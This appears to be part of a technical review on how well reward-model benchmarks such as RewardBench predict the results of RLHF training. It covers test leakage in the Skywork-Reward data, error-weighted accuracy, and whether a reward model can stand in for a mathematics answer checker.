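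Training data can match the conditions of use as well as those of a test, however, and the Tülu data had this advantage. The 16 responses came from a Tülu model, and some of the Tülu training pairs contain that model's responses. The requests for reinforcement learning also came from the Tülu collection.

### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu chat model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The chat model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training.

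| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu models, with Tülu data | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tülu, with Skywork data only | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on deliberately flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

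In the first row, a range of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 corresponds to a range of about one point after training. The test identifies very bad reward models but doesn't distinguish between decent ones. The Llama-based models had the highest scores and made the best choices among 16 responses, yet one of them improved the chat model by only 0.4 points.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the chat model should come from the same family. They also find that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, but they don't show that this causes the poor training results. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

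Frick and colleagues compared reward models' test scores with people's opinions of chatbots trained with those models. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 requests. For each request, the highest-scoring response became "chosen" and a randomly picked one became "rejected". They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

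The chatbots' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, so the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine ended slightly below the untrained model's 1178. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their tests and these ratings. PPE Preference was the best predictor, while RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

Three things limit what these figures show. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Only models with high RewardBench scores were chosen, which left little variation in those scores to compare with the results. PPE Preference also had an advantage, because Arena visitors supplied its labels, most of the training requests and the final judgments. For preferences that differ from person to person, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more closely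 than those of other benchmarks with performance in both best-of-N selection and PPO.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A test counts every wrong ranking equally, but the effect of an error on training depends on which responses the chat model tends to write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In the simplest case, the strength with which training pushes the model towards a response is the response's probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward.

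Suppose a chat model writes three kinds of note about the barking dog, and a faulty reward model ranks the clumsy but friendly note below the threat:

| Note | Probability | True reward | Push | Faulty reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 40% | 0.1 | −0.136 | 0.1 | −0.016 |
| Clumsy but friendly | 50% | 0.6 | +0.080 | 0.0 | −0.070 |
| Polite | 10% | 1.0 | +0.056 | 1.0 | +0.086 |

The true rewards push the model most strongly towards the clumsy note, because the model already writes it often. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. The faulty reward pushes the model towards the polite note instead, although it barely discourages the threat at first. Reward errors on responses that the model almost never writes have little effect either way.

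Shang and colleagues therefore designed versions of ranking accuracy that weigh errors by their likely harm. These usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. So a labelling method that leads to a 5% error rate could be harmless for one chat model and damaging for another.

### When test requests leak into training data

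Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe a leak of test data into the first version of their 80,000 pairs. The RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 requests in the pairs might overlap with the RewardBench test. These requests came from Magpie Ultra, a collection in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrote both the users' requests and the responses. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama had been trained on the test's requests and reproduced them.

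A program that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words found overlaps in other popular collections too:

| Training set | RewardBench requests with a match | Training requests with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, second version | 460 | 445 |

The first Skywork set contained matches for 23% of RewardBench's 2,985 requests. For the second version, the team deleted the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra but left scattered matches in other sources.

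With the cleaned data, the 8-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. This suggests that the overlap hadn't inflated the results, perhaps because seeing a request doesn't reveal which of two new responses is better. A leak of the responses and labels would be more serious.

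Developers can also overfit to a test without copying anything from it, by repeatedly choosing the data that raise their score on it. Further filtering raised the larger Skywork model's score to 96.8, but the team did not release that version, saying it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting. In their later work on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer tests than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

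About 70% of the requests in RewardBench 2 were unpublished when they were collected, which protects it from leaks before that point. PPE Correctness is more exposed to leaks because it reuses well-known benchmarks. PPE Preference can be updated with new votes.

### Can a reward model replace a checker?

A reward model that has learned to recognise correct answers should be able to train a chat model on mathematics without a checker. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no chat training. Every run used PPO and made 15 passes over 5,000 requests, and only the requests and the reward changed between runs.

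The mathematics problems came from MATH, and a rule checked the final answers. The "web" questions covered many subjects, mostly scientific, and Ma and colleagues' small model checked the answers. The chat requests came from UltraFeedback. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork-Reward-V2, and it was never given a reference answer.

| Requests | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
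|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
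| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH500, the reward model did about as well as the checker, even with chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics. Most differences between the trained models are within the noise, since two runs of the same mixed configuration differed by 2 points. The checker's lead on the harder AIME problems may also be noise, because those two runs differed by 1.5 points there.

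A checker failed as a substitute for the reward model in conversation, which it improved much less than the reward model did with chat requests. The gap between them on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31 points to 13 when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, but the reward model still scored higher.

Much of the improvement in mathematics may have come from an untuned model learning to give complete, usable answers, rather than from a reward model that checks solutions. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's programming score by 24 points, and training on only 1,000 chat requests raised its MATH500 score to 76.4. Yin and colleagues argue that the model made fewer reasoning errors and that better formatting explains little of the improvement. However, they counted endlessly repetitive and otherwise broken responses as reasoning errors, so learning to avoid those would look like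 better reasoning.

A model that already had chat training gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 43.6 to 46.8 on MATH500 with the checker and mathematics problems, and to 47.2 with the reward model and chat requests.

So a strong reward model can replace a checker when the aim is to bring out skills the chat model already has. The experiments don't show that it can teach new mathematics or remain reliable during long training, when a chat model has more time to find the reward model's mistakes. All the reward models tested also learned from the same Skywork data, so one trained on a weaker dataset might not work as well.

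If a checker is available, using both rewards in turn looks promising. A model trained on mathematics with the checker and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but it scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2 after training on chat alone.

### What would a convincing test hold fixed?

A fair comparison of two labelling methods would use the same requests, responses, base model and number of pairs, so that only the labels differ. The number of pairs may be hard to match, because one method may produce a tie where the other produces a winner. Researchers could compare the methods first on the pairs that both label, then on everything each method produces for the same cost. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

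The tests should include labels from more than one source, or the method whose labels are most like the test's will score highest. The researchers should then use each reward model to choose among answers and to train a chat model from the same family.

Some published comparisons come close:

| Comparison | Same requests and responses | Same base model | Same amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
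| Original or random labels for HelpSteer2 (Afsharrad and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two reward model tests |
| Human choices or safety rules for HH-RLHF (Li, Gao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety pairs, two runs |
| Annotators with or without extra tools (Liu, Zeng and colleagues) | No, but similar sets | Yes | Not stated | Average of reward model tests |
| DeepSeek-GRM with or without MATH data | No | Yes | No | RewardBench |
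| Tülu or Skywork data (Malik and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Tests and both uses |
| Reward for verdicts, or for verdicts and reasons (Lai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tests and trained chatbots |

The first two comparisons meet the standard for the training data, but they test only the reward models, and the first uses artificial errors. Lai and colleagues go furthest by also training chatbots with the resulting reward models, but they vary how the reward model learns to justify a verdict and keep the preference labels the same. Yin and colleagues' two runs on mathematics are also well controlled, with the same problems in the same order, but they compare a checker with one finished reward model rather than two ways of labelling a reward model's training data.
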